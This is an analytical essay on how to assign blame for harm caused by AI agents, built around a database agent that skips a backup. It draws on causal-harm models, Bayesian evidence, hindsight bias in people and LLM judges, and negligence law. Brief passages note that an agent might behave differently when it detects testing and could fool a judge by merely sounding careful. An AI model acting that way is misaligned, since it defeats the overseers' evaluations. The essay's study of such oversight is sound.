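An agent that tried above all to avoid *causing* harm could make the harm more likely. In Beckers's example, a bomb will explode if either of two switches is on, and an assassin thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the other switch. Turning on his own switch raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100% but, because of how the detonators are wired, lowers the chance that his choice *causes* the explosion from 60% to 40%. Beckers therefore puts the probability of the harm first and uses the probability of causing it only to break ties.

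### Counterfactual harm

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) provides a measure that includes how bad the result was. The paper describes a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Doctors prefer the treatment that never kills anyone, but survival rates alone don't distinguish the two.

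Richens and colleagues measure harm by how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken a *default action*. If the person would have been no better off, the harm is zero. With "no treatment" as the default, the treatment that kills 20% of patients has an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, because half of them would have survived without it. The other treatment has an expected harm of 0.

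Suppose making a backup is the default for the database. An agent that skips it and loses the records does 500 − 1 = 499 units of harm, and the expected harm before the patch is 499*p*. Richens and colleagues model a *harm averse* decision-maker by subtracting λ times the expected harm from the expected value. At *p* = 0.001, skipping the backup saves 0.5 units on average. With λ = 10, the penalty for expected harm is 10 × 0.499 = 4.99 units, which outweighs the saving, so the agent should make a backup. At *p* = 0.00001, the penalty is only about 0.05 units, and skipping is still right.

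Harm aversion seems reasonable for an agent that works on other people's property. In a model of drug doses, Richens and colleagues found that a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

But the verdict depends heavily on the default. Suppose the operator has always patched without backups, so a reviewer takes *skipping* as the default. An agent that skips then counts as doing no harm even if it loses the records, because it did what the default required. Making a backup now counts as harming the operator by 1 unit whenever the backup is unnecessary. At *p* = 0.01 this happens 99 times in 100, so with λ = 10 the average penalty is 9.9 units, which is more than the 4 units that a backup saves on average. A harm-averse agent would therefore skip the backup, even though skipping is careless in this case.

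Richens and colleagues choose the default action partly by asking what the agent owes people. Alice normally doesn't harm Bob by not giving him a set of golf clubs, but she does if she is a shop clerk and he has already paid for them. This is sensible, but it means the reviewer must decide what the agent ought to have done before calculating the harm. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, but someone has to choose that level too.

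### Dividing responsibility between several parties

Some formal work from 2026 leaves the agent's beliefs out. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, consider two self-driving cars approaching a snowy junction. If the first car brakes, it has a 20% chance of failing to stop, and the second has a 60% chance. Neither brakes, and they crash. There was a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of a crash even if both had braked, so Mu and Najib divide only the remaining 0.88 between them. They use the *Shapley value*, which averages how much each car adds to the probability of a crash, depending on whether the other car's decision is already fixed:

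- first car: ½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ × (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car gets a larger share because braking was more likely to work for it. The calculation does not depend on whether either car had information about the snow. Mu and Najib accordingly say that they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, assign responsibility to the people and companies behind an agent. Each party's share is proportional to how much it raised the probability of the harm, but is zero if the party couldn't reasonably have foreseen the harm. Suppose the operator's policy of allowing patches without backups added 0.01 to the probability of a loss, and a faulty monitoring tool added 0.005. If both the operator and the toolmaker could have foreseen the loss, the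 operator's share is twice the toolmaker's. If the toolmaker couldn't have foreseen it, its share is zero.

Hu and colleagues judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed actor in the same role should have anticipated, so nobody can escape responsibility by staying ignorant. This prevents the closed-log problem, but somebody must decide whether the harm was foreseeable, yes or no, before the calculation starts. The shares of responsibility must also add up to 1, with any remainder going to institutions such as regulators, so the institutions get all of it if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Yet Hu and colleagues also say that institutions bear the remainder when they could have closed the gap and failed to. It is unclear who is responsible if the institutions did nothing wrong either, and it would be reasonable to say that nobody is responsible for pure bad luck.

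It may be better to report the elements of responsibility separately than to combine them into one number. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes an auditing system that does this for each party, with separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm. If a party was negligent but made no difference to the outcome, the system records the breach without attributing the outcome to that party. An agent that skipped a required backup but lost nothing would therefore have a breach on its record, which a reviewer could use as evidence about the agent without treating it as having destroyed anything.

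### Where do the probabilities come from?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that agents don't really "have" complete probabilities and values, and that working them out takes a lot of computation. *Operational Agency* (2026), however, claims that an AI system's internal risk assessments can supply the probabilities and losses for a similar formula in negligence law. That could work for a system that records a numerical estimate before it acts. But a language model might write only that data loss is "unlikely". If the reviewer takes this to mean 0.1, the agent's degree of blameworthiness is 0.09, but if the reviewer takes it to mean 0.001, the degree is 0.0009. The reviewer needs to know only whether *p* was above 0.002 to apply the expected-outcome standard, but the word "unlikely" leaves even that unclear.

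It is also hard to infer an agent's probabilities from its behaviour. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which researchers assume an agent is maximising some unknown reward and look for the one that best explains what it did. But an agent that thinks the risk is tiny and an agent that knows *p* is 0.01 but undervalues the records might both skip a backup.

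Even if we knew an agent's probabilities, using them would excuse biased beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines an agent's expected harm by the agent's own internal model. If that model omits a rare state, the expected harm from that state is zero, however careless the agent was in forming the model. Beckers's epistemic condition has the same problem. He introduces it as a requirement that the agent *should* have been able to foresee the outcome, but his formal definition uses the agent's own probabilities.

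Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by letting the evaluator use probabilities other than the agent's own. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings sent to him, and a patient with a heart condition dies. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities he would have had if he had read the warnings. For the agent that trusted a summary page and never opened the full log, using the probabilities it would have had after reading the log raises its blameworthiness from 0.000009 to 0.009.

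The list of alternatives also affects the result. If the agent can only make a backup or skip it, an evaluator may choose N = 2, which gives a blameworthiness of 0.01 × ½ = 0.005 at *p* = 0.01. If the agent can also refuse to patch, at a cost of 20 units, N must be above 20, which raises the blameworthiness to more than 0.0095, although nobody thinks the agent should have refused. If the agent had no backup tool and could only patch or refuse, N = 21 would give about 0.0005.

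Adding "open the full log" to the list doesn't help the evaluator judge the agent that never looked. As with the expected-outcome standard, opening the log seems almost pointless by the agent's own estimate, so the evaluator must first decide whether a careful agent would have opened it.

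## How much does a bad outcome tell us about the system?

A bad outcome can reveal carelessness that nobody had noticed. The strength of that evidence depends on how often a careful system would have had the same result. For example, a single loss of records is strong evidence of a defect if careful systems almost never lose records, but weak evidence if they lose them fairly often. In both cases, the loss is evidence about how careful the system was and does not change the standard for judging it.

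A bad outcome is often evidence of carelessness, which gives people who deny resultant luck a way to explain why outcomes seem to matter so much. We seldom know exactly how careless a driver was, so when he kills a child we suspect, often rightly, that he was driving worse than the people who got home safely. Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, credit suggestions along these lines to Norvin Richards, Judith Jarvis Thomson and Brian Rosebury, among others. Nagel's two drivers, only one of whom kills a child, are unusual because he stipulates that they were equally negligent. The death is therefore not evidence that one drove worse than the other, though we may still treat it as evidence out of habit.

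The same is true of an AI agent. If the trajectory shows that the agent read a log of recent crashes and skipped the backup anyway, the reviewer already knows it was careless, and the loss adds no further evidence. The loss matters more when the trajectory doesn't make clear whether the agent was careful.

### What one loss shows

Suppose 10% of systems are careless and lose records in 1 task in 100, while careful systems lose them in 1 task in 100,000. An operator picks a system at random, and it loses the records on its first task. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

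Pr(careless | loss) = (0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.00001) = 0.001 / 0.001009 ≈ 99%

If a million operators did this, about 1,000 of them would lose records to a careless system and only 9 to a careful one.

Now suppose careful systems lose records in 1 task in 500. This is plausible because 1 in 500 is the highest risk at which a careful agent could rightly skip the backup. A million operators would then suffer about 1,000 losses from careless systems and 1,800 from careful ones. A system that lost records would have about a 36% chance of being careless, so it is still more likely to be careful.

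The result also depends on how common careless systems are to begin with. If only 1 system in 1,000 is careless, a loss raises the probability that the system is careless to about 50%, even when careful systems fail only once in 100,000 tasks.

Careless systems succeed 99 times in 100, so one success lowers the probability that a system is careless only from 10% to about 9.9%.

Most agents do far more than one task, and copies of a model share the same training, so a reviewer should count all the tasks that the copies have done. The table shows the probability that a system is careless, starting from 10% and assuming the tasks are independent.

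| Record so far | If careful systems fail in 1 task in 100,000 | If careful systems fail in 1 task in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task, records lost | 99% | 36% |
| 1 task, nothing lost | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 100 tasks, nothing lost | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 200 tasks, one loss | 94% | 10% |
| 300 tasks, nothing lost | 0.5% | 1.0% |

In the right-hand column, one loss in 200 tasks leaves the probability almost unchanged. A careless system would average two losses and a careful one 0.4, and both are about equally likely to have exactly one. So a reviewer who hears about a disaster needs to find out how many similar tasks ended well.

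A loss can also be evidence about the world. Suppose a reviewer was 99% sure that a patch had a 0.00001 chance of destroying the records, and allowed a 1% chance that the true figure was 0.01. After a loss, the reviewer should be about 91% sure that the figure was 0.01. The reviewer can reasonably conclude that the patch was more dangerous than anyone thought, but that doesn't show that the agent should have known. Kneer and Machery make the same point about people. Ethics and criminal law generally define negligence by the risk as it stood at the time of the action. Revising our estimate of the risk afterwards may be rational, but it doesn't by itself justify calling the unlucky person more negligent.

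### How many harmless runs are enough?

An operator may also want to know how often a system causes a loss, whether or not anyone would call it careless. Suppose it completes *n* tasks and loses nothing. If its true rate of loss is *r* and the tasks are independent, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

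(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *r* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *r* the logarithm of 1 − *r* is about −*r*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean tasks, the bound is about 3%. It takes about 1,500 clean tasks to show that the rate is below 0.002, and about 300,000 to show that it is below 1 in 100,000. If one task ends in a loss, the bound becomes about 4.7/*n*, and the operator needs nearly 2,400 tasks to bring it below 0.002.

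The 95% bound means that a system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing such a clean record. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because that probability depends on what the operator believed beforehand.

The calculation is too optimistic if the runs are correlated. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,255 runs in which AI agents wrote tests for software bugs. These covered only 158 tasks, and because runs of the same task are not independent, the researchers calculated their margins of error using whole tasks as the units. Results also clustered by project, with 91% of the tests that met the main criterion coming from two of the seven projects. If an operator runs 150 tasks ten times each and every repeat of a task ends the same way, the 1,500 runs contain no more information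 than 150, and the upper bound is 2% instead of 0.2%.

Test conditions may also differ from real use. If no test database was ever in the rare state, a clean record is no evidence of what the agent does to a database in that state. And the agent might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested.

Developers can learn more from each run by counting how often the agent skips the backup after reading a crash log. Suppose careless agents skip it in 70 out of 100 runs and careful agents in 2 out of 100. One skipped backup then raises the probability that the agent is careless from 10% to about 80%, and one completed backup lowers it to about 3%. Lowering it that far through ordinary tasks would take roughly 120 of them without a loss. Developers can run this test on a dummy database.

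### How people judge after a bad outcome

The calculations above depend on an estimate of what the risk was before the loss, and people are bad at making that estimate once they know what happened. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had participants read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average. Those told that the British had won judged that the victory had been about 57% likely.

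This is hindsight bias, one of the better-established findings in psychology. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified over 800 articles on it, and notes that safety experts often blame it for accident reports that teach less than they could. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports the bias both when comparing different people and when comparing the same person's judgements with and without knowledge of the outcome.

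Outcome bias is a separate error, in which people rate a decision as worse because it ended badly. Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) demonstrated it in five studies. In one case, a doctor goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more favourably if the patient survived, although they had all the information the doctor had, including the death rate. When asked, they generally said that the outcome shouldn't count. Hindsight about the risk is not an obvious explanation, since participants had been told what it was.

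For blame, however, Kneer and Machery's experiments suggest that much of the effect comes from misjudging what the person should have foreseen. In one, 196 participants each read one version of a story about a parent who leaves a two-year-old beside a full bath for five minutes. Those whose version ended with the child drowning blamed the parent more, judged the action more wrong and less permissible, and thought it deserved more punishment. A separate study had 95 participants read both versions, and in that set-up most people blame the two parents equally.

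Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, followed this up with ten experiments on 2,043 people. In the first, a strawberry farmer's workers live near a river that flooded two years ago. This year, she spends the flood-protection money on refurbishing their kitchens. In one version the river stays low, and in the other a downpour "that nobody saw coming" floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. Participants who read about the flood thought that it had been more likely and that the farmer was more negligent and more to blame. The outcome had no clear remaining effect on blame once Kneer and Skoczeń controlled for participants' ratings of her negligence and of her reasons for expecting no flood.

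Some of this might be rational, because the river was low all season in the harmless version, and readers could take that as information about the risk. In *Hindsight bias is not a bias* (2019), the philosopher Brian Hedden rejects the assumption that hindsight judgements are errors. Kneer and Skoczeń reply that the effect is much smaller when people see both versions and can consider whether the outcome should matter. This suggests that participants would regard much of the effect as a mistake.

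Punishment works differently. In the flood experiment, participants' judgements of probability and negligence explained only about a third of the outcome's effect on punishment. Nobes (2023) found that people usually assign severe punishment when, and only when, someone was negligent and the result was bad. *They should have known better*, a study of judgements about a driver, found the same pattern. This pattern resembles Nagel's suggestion that culpability is fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, although people seem to apply it to punishment more than to blame.

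These findings suggest that the reasonable-agent standard is hard to apply, because knowing the outcome can lead even a reviewer who sincerely tries to ignore it to overestimate what a careful agent would have foreseen. The same error can affect the Bayesian calculation. If hindsight makes a loss look easy to avoid, the reviewer may assume that careful systems fail once in 100,000 tasks when the true rate is once in 500. The reviewer would then be 99% sure that the system was careless, when the correct figure is 36%.

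### How people blame AI agents

People seem to judge AI agents and humans by similar factors. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 participants a story about "Jarvis", who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Some versions have a dry season, in which many people fall ill, and others a rainy one, in which nobody does. The kind of agent did not significantly affect how wrong participants thought the action was. Knowledge accounted for about 19% of the variation not explained by the other factors, and outcome for only about 2%.

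Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, looked at how people divide responsibility between an AI system and its user. In their first study, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, the 50 participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45. For how foreseeable the outcome was, the AI got 68 and the user 38. Another study varied who chose what:

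| Who made the choices | Blame: AI | Blame: user | Foreseeability: AI | Foreseeability: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 47 | 87 | 52 | 81 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 74 | 50 | 69 | 42 |
| AI chose both | 73 | 49 | 69 | 41 |

Participants blamed a party more when it chose the hacking, and also rated it as better able to foresee the harm. The second result is stranger, because the AI carries out the hacking in every version and so should be about equally able to foresee that account holders will lose money. Yet its foreseeability rating was 17 points lower when the user ordered the hacking. Perhaps participants were partly rating how much each party was at fault. If so, a reviewer should check what information the AI had rather than rely on people's impressions of what it could have foreseen.

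When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and the human doing the hacking, participants consistently saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even when both did the same thing. In a version that included the developer, participants rated the developer as a major cause and gave the user, but not the AI, a smaller causal role.

Every story in the two studies above ended in financial loss, so the ratings don't show how much the outcome affected them. Other research on AI and blame has mixed results. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blame self-driving cars more than humans, and a healthcare study that found little difference. They also cite Stuart and Kneer, who found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision.

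### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Developers increasingly use one language model, often called a *judge*, to grade another's trajectories. A judge might give too much weight to results, whether good or bad. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes a bias called fallacy oversight, in which judges ignore errors in the reasoning and check only whether the final result is correct. Such a judge in effect applies the actual-outcome standard.

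One way to test a model for hindsight bias, used in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), is to have it predict what independent evaluators would estimate, both before and after it sees the true value. The evaluators don't know the true value, so the model shows hindsight bias if its second prediction is closer to that value.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) used 90 short descriptions of everyday events, each with two possible outcomes. Models estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate calls, they were told that the outcome had happened, then asked to set this aside and estimate its likelihood from the situation alone. Hindsight bias would make these second estimates higher, but GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower ones. Removing the instruction to set the outcome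 aside raised Sonnet's estimates by about 4 percentage points and those of Gemini in its high-effort setting by about 1 point.

The models may have overcorrected when told to ignore the outcome, but Jhang does not identify a cause and notes that the models may have seen the test items before. Estimating the chances of an everyday event is also a different task from grading an agent.

Yan and colleagues came closer to testing grading. Their agents had to write a test that would catch a known software bug, and an AI judge rated the quality of the work. The researchers used a repair the agents had never seen to determine whether each test was good. They then measured how often the judge rated a randomly chosen good attempt above a randomly chosen bad one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Their largest judge scored 0.728 from the trajectory alone. When the researchers also told it whether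 the agent's test had run and failed on the faulty code, as a useful test must, it scored 0.831. Showing it the correct repair made no clear difference.

Knowing the result changed the judge's ratings, but this isn't necessarily outcome bias. A test that doesn't run is a bad test, and the judge was right to take that into account. By contrast, it would be a mistake to mark down the database agent that read a clean log.

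None of these studies gives a judge two trajectories that are identical except for their endings, which would be the direct test. A developer could take the trajectory of the agent that read a clean log, write one ending in which the patch works and another in which it destroys the records, and show each version to the judge in a separate call. If the judge rated the agent as more careful in one version than in the other, the difference would be outcome bias or hindsight bias.

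### Hiding the outcome from the judge

Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the effect of an outcome on people's judgments. Some participants estimated the probability of harm before they learned the outcome, and some thought about other ways the story could have ended. Both methods reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Having an expert state what the probability had been before the event worked best. Heather Lench and colleagues also found that imagining other endings had an effect, in a 2014 study that Nautilus describes. After imagining how nobody might have been hurt, participants recommended a lighter punishment for a man who had thrown a brick off a bridge. Baron and Hershey's participants were biased by the outcome even though they knew the probability, so a reviewer who has an expert's figure might still do better not to know the outcome.

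Hiding the outcome is often easy with an AI agent, because the reviewer can cut off the trajectory just before the result appears. *Counsel* (2026) uses a version of this design, in which a judge evaluates each step using only the information the agent had when it took that step.

Judges can still tell good work from bad without knowing the outcome. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), where agents answer questions about videos, three judge models scored 600 runs without seeing the correct answers. All three gave substantially higher scores to the runs that had reached the right answer. Yan and colleagues found that their largest judge's blind score helped predict whether a test was good, even after controlling for the visible result and the cost of the run. Four smaller or less capable judges added no clear predictive value, so a developer should check that a judge is good enough before relying on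 it.

Telling a judge to ignore the outcome is probably less reliable than hiding it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found that showing models a previous score for the same text changed the ratings of most of the eight models studied. In the case where the researchers tried an explicit warning and step-by-step reasoning, neither reduced the effect. *ExAnte*, by Liu, Wei and colleagues, found that language models often use later knowledge even when the instructions set a cutoff date. Hiding the outcome of a well-known incident may therefore not work either, since the judge's training data may include it.

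Hiding the outcome doesn't remove every source of error. When Yan and colleagues withheld all the raw tool outputs, their largest judge did almost as well, at 0.718, so it may have been relying on the agent's own account of its work. If so, an agent that merely sounds careful could score well. A judge that sees only runs from incidents may also guess that something went wrong. Mixing in similar runs that ended well would help, and would show whether the judge finds the same faults in those.

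Hindsight is still useful for working out what would have been best. *RealICU* (2026) grades AI agents on intensive-care decisions using labels from doctors who knew each patient's whole course. The agents see only the data up to each decision. The comparison can show where better predictions would have helped a patient. But an agent could lose marks for missing something nobody could have known then, so a low score doesn't show that it was careless.

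Once the judge has scored the action, the reviewer can use the outcome to estimate how likely the system is to be careless, but should count it only once. Suppose careful systems fail in 1 task in 500 and careless ones in about 1 in 100. A loss then raises the probability of carelessness from 10% to 36%. If the judge has already marked the agent down for the loss, and the reviewer treats the low score as separate evidence, the same loss could raise the probability to about 74%.

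## How does negligence law decide what should have been foreseen?

Courts hear a negligence claim only after somebody has suffered harm, so judges and juries are prone to the same hindsight bias as anyone who reviews a failed run. They apply a version of the reasonable-agent standard, under which defendants are negligent if they took less care than a reasonable person would have, given what such a person would have known at the time.

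A claimant has to establish duty, breach, causation, and damage that is not too remote. Foreseeability matters at several of these steps, but what the defendant should have foreseen differs each time. Most of the cases below are English, but courts in other common-law countries use broadly similar steps.

| Step | What the claimant must show | Where foreseeability comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The defendant had to take care not to harm people in the claimant's position | A reasonable person would have foreseen that carelessness might harm such people |
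| Breach | The defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have | The risk was likely and serious enough to call for a precaution |
| Causation | The damage would not have happened without the breach | Mostly irrelevant, unless something unexpected happened in between |
| Remoteness | The damage is closely enough related to the breach | A reasonable person would have foreseen damage of that kind |

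Suppose a software company supplies the database agent, and the operator who lost the records sues the company. The company could obviously foresee that a careless patch might harm the database's owner, but foreseeability is not always enough to establish a duty of care. Courts are reluctant to recognise a duty for purely financial losses, so in practice the operator might rely on a contract instead. The harder questions usually come at the later steps.

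### Is an honest mistake a defence?

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant built a hayrick near the edge of his land. Damp hay can heat up and catch fire on its own, and over five weeks people repeatedly warned him that his rick might. He had insurance, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said he would "chance it". He did make a chimney through the hay, but this may have made things worse. The rick caught fire and the flames destroyed his neighbour's cottages.

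His lawyers argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement. If he had, they said, he should not have to pay for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". The court rejected this. Chief Justice Tindal thought such a rule would be as variable as the length of each person's foot, and held everyone to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence.

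This in effect rejects the belief-relative standard. Someone who sincerely but foolishly thinks a rick is safe is still negligent, and the neighbour's loss of his cottages is the same whether the defendant was foolish or selfish. The defendant might have lost under his own test too, since he said "he would chance it", which suggests he knew there was a risk. One of the judges thought he had been relying on his insurance.

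English courts judge children by what an ordinary child of the same age would foresee, which would help Don, the boy who fed his sister rotten meat. But they hold learner drivers to the standard of competent drivers, so a learner who does their best can be legally negligent without deserving much moral blame.

### How likely does the harm have to be?

A reasonable person does not guard against everything that could happen. On 9 August 1947, a batsman at Cheetham Cricket Club hit a ball out of the ground, and it struck Bessie Stone in the road outside her house, nearly 100 yards away. She sued the club, and the case reached the House of Lords as *Bolton v Stone* (1951). According to the evidence, balls had reached the road about six times in 38 years. The club knew that this could happen again and that a ball might hit someone, so her injury was foreseeable in the sense that anyone could have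 imagined it.

She still lost. Lord Porter held that a remote possibility of injury was not enough and that there must be "sufficient probability to lead a reasonable man to anticipate it". Otherwise nobody could safely drive a car. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *No liability for cricket ball injury* (2021), the English High Court reaffirmed the decision in November 2020, after a lower court tried to distinguish it.

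Courts also consider how severe an injury could be, so people can't always ignore a risk because its probability is low, even though Lord Porter's test alone might suggest that they can. In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), decided a few months earlier, an employer had not provided goggles for a worker who it knew had only one good eye. The chance of an accident was the same for him as for his colleagues, but an accident could blind him completely, so the House of Lords held that his employer had to take more care.

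In *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty (The Wagon Mound)* (1966), Lord Reid added the qualification that a reasonable person neglects a real but small risk only for a valid reason, such as the considerable expense of eliminating it. A ship had spilled oil into Sydney Harbour. The crew had no good reason to let the oil escape, so even a small risk of fire was enough for liability.

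The agent that read a clean log had a valid reason to skip the backup, because making one would have used far more resources than it saved on average. Lord Reid's reasoning suggests that if backups had used no resources, the agent should have made one.

### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to put this balance into a formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a decision of the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. In January 1944 a tug's deckhand and a harbourmaster adjusted the lines holding a row of barges to a pier in New York. The barges broke loose, and one of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker whose propeller made a hole in the barge. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the bargee, its attendant, had left 21 hours earlier and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

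The *Anna C*'s owner wanted compensation, and the other companies argued that it should bear part of the loss because its bargee was absent. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty to guard against a barge breaking away depends on the probability that this happens (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable for failing to take the precautions if:

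B < P × L

Hand decided that, in such a busy harbour, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He reached this decision without putting any figures into the formula, and he left open whether someone had to be aboard at night. The owner recovered its losses from the collision in full but had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking. The owner could not avoid that share by arguing that other people had mishandled the lines, because a reasonable owner would have expected some carelessness in the rush of wartime work.

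For the database, B is 1 unit and L is 500, so skipping the backup is negligent when 1 < 500*P*, or *P* > 0.002. The expected-outcome standard gives the same threshold. Negligence law, however, uses the value of *P* that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have estimated, which may be higher than the figure the agent's own evidence supported.

Precautions often reduce a risk without removing it, in which case B should be compared with the reduction in expected loss. Suppose a partial backup uses 0.2 units and protects 90% of the records' value. At *p* = 0.001 the expected loss is 0.5 units, so a full backup is not worth 1 unit. But the partial backup saves 0.45 units on average, so an agent that makes no backup is negligent. Going from a partial to a full backup would use another 0.8 units to save 0.05.

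The formula can also require an agent to look for information. Suppose one clean-looking summary page in 1,000 leaves out a log entry that puts *p* at 0.01, and there is no other danger. The overall risk is then 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. An agent that opens the log and finds the entry can give up 1 unit for a backup instead of facing an expected loss of 5. Opening every log saves an average of 0.001 × 4 = 0.004 units per log, so a careful agent opens them all if the burden of opening each one is lower than that. To find that an agent should have opened the log, a court needs evidence about how often summaries leave out such entries.

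### Objections to the Hand formula

Courts rarely have numbers to put into the formula. Hand admitted in a later case, *Moisan v. Loftus* (1949), that the formula applies a quantitative test to things with no common measure. American judges usually instruct juries to consider what a reasonably careful person would do, without mentioning the formula. If the figures are guesses, the formula can make a verdict look more precise than it is, and hindsight can inflate P without anyone noticing.

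It also requires B and L to be in the same units, even when B is a company's money and L is somebody's life. Many people think a company that openly does this calculation and decides to let a few customers die has done something morally worse than miscalculating.

Another problem is that the burden and the loss can fall on different people. Suppose the records belong to a customer and *p* is 0.0019. The expected loss is 0.95 units, so the formula allows the supplier to save 1 unit by skipping the backup, while the customer bears the whole risk. In *Bolton v Stone*, Lord Reid took a stricter view of substantial risks. He thought that if a club cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, it should not play there at all. This view departs from Hand's formula, but it is compatible with Lord Reid's later remark about expense, which concerned small risks.

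The usual defence of the formula, which the legal scholar Richard Posner developed in the 1970s, is that a society wastes resources if it gives up more to prevent accidents than the accidents would have destroyed. That is a good reason to compare burdens with risks, but it does not show that a person who imposes a risk on others may treat their losses exactly like his own savings. A reviewer can often use the formula without settling this, because in many cases B and PL are far apart.

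### 1947 knowledge and 1954 spectacles

In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the England and Wales Court of Appeal considered the case of two men who were paralysed from the waist down after minor operations at Chesterfield hospital on 13 October 1947. The hospital kept its glass ampoules of anaesthetic in phenol, a disinfectant, to prevent infection. Phenol had seeped into two of the ampoules through cracks too fine to see. The anaesthetist, Dr Graham, knew that phenol in the spine would be extremely dangerous and inspected each ampoule for cracks, but it had never occurred to him that there could be cracks he couldn't see.

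Dr Graham only had to ask a nurse to add a deep dye to the phenol, and the dye would have revealed the contamination. Under the Hand formula, the burden was so small and the injury so terrible that even a slight risk would have required the dye. But competent anaesthetists in 1947 did not know of the risk. A textbook first drew the British profession's attention to it in 1951. Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the 1947 accident "with 1954 spectacles", and the court found that Dr Graham had not been negligent. Denning added that running the same risk in 1954 would be negligent.

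He also worried that if hospitals were liable for everything that went wrong, doctors would think more of their own safety than of their patients.

The men were still entitled to an explanation. The judges discussed a rule of evidence known as *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself", under which an accident can itself be evidence of negligence if negligence is its more likely cause. This resembles the Bayesian reasoning about AI systems. If there is a 99% chance, given a loss, that the system was careless, an explanation is due, while a 36% chance would not be enough. Once the facts are known, as they were in *Roe*, the court no longer needs the inference.

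### Professionals and common practice

English courts judge doctors and other professionals by the standards of their own profession, under a test from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). Mr Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor gave without a muscle relaxant. Doctors disagreed about whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors would do something else. The jury found for the hospital.

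This protects professionals from judges who know less than they do, but it could also let a profession excuse its own bad habits. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords held that experts must have weighed the relevant risks and benefits, and that a court can reject their opinion if it has no logical basis. The Lords expected such rejections to be rare. Here they accepted the evidence of the hospital's experts, and the claim failed.

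If most AI developers let their agents patch databases after reading only a summary page, *Bolam* suggests that a developer who does the same is probably not negligent. *Bolitho* would let a court reject that conclusion if nobody had weighed the effort of reading the log against the danger of not reading it. It is less clear which engineers would count as a responsible body of opinion in a field where practices change every few months.

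### Which damage counts?

A negligent defendant is not liable for everything that follows. The claimant first has to show that the damage would not have happened without the negligence. If the database's disk was about to fail and would have destroyed the backup too, the agent's carelessness made no difference. Foreseeability has no part in that test, but it matters when something happens between the careless act and the damage, because an event that nobody could reasonably expect may break the chain of causation.

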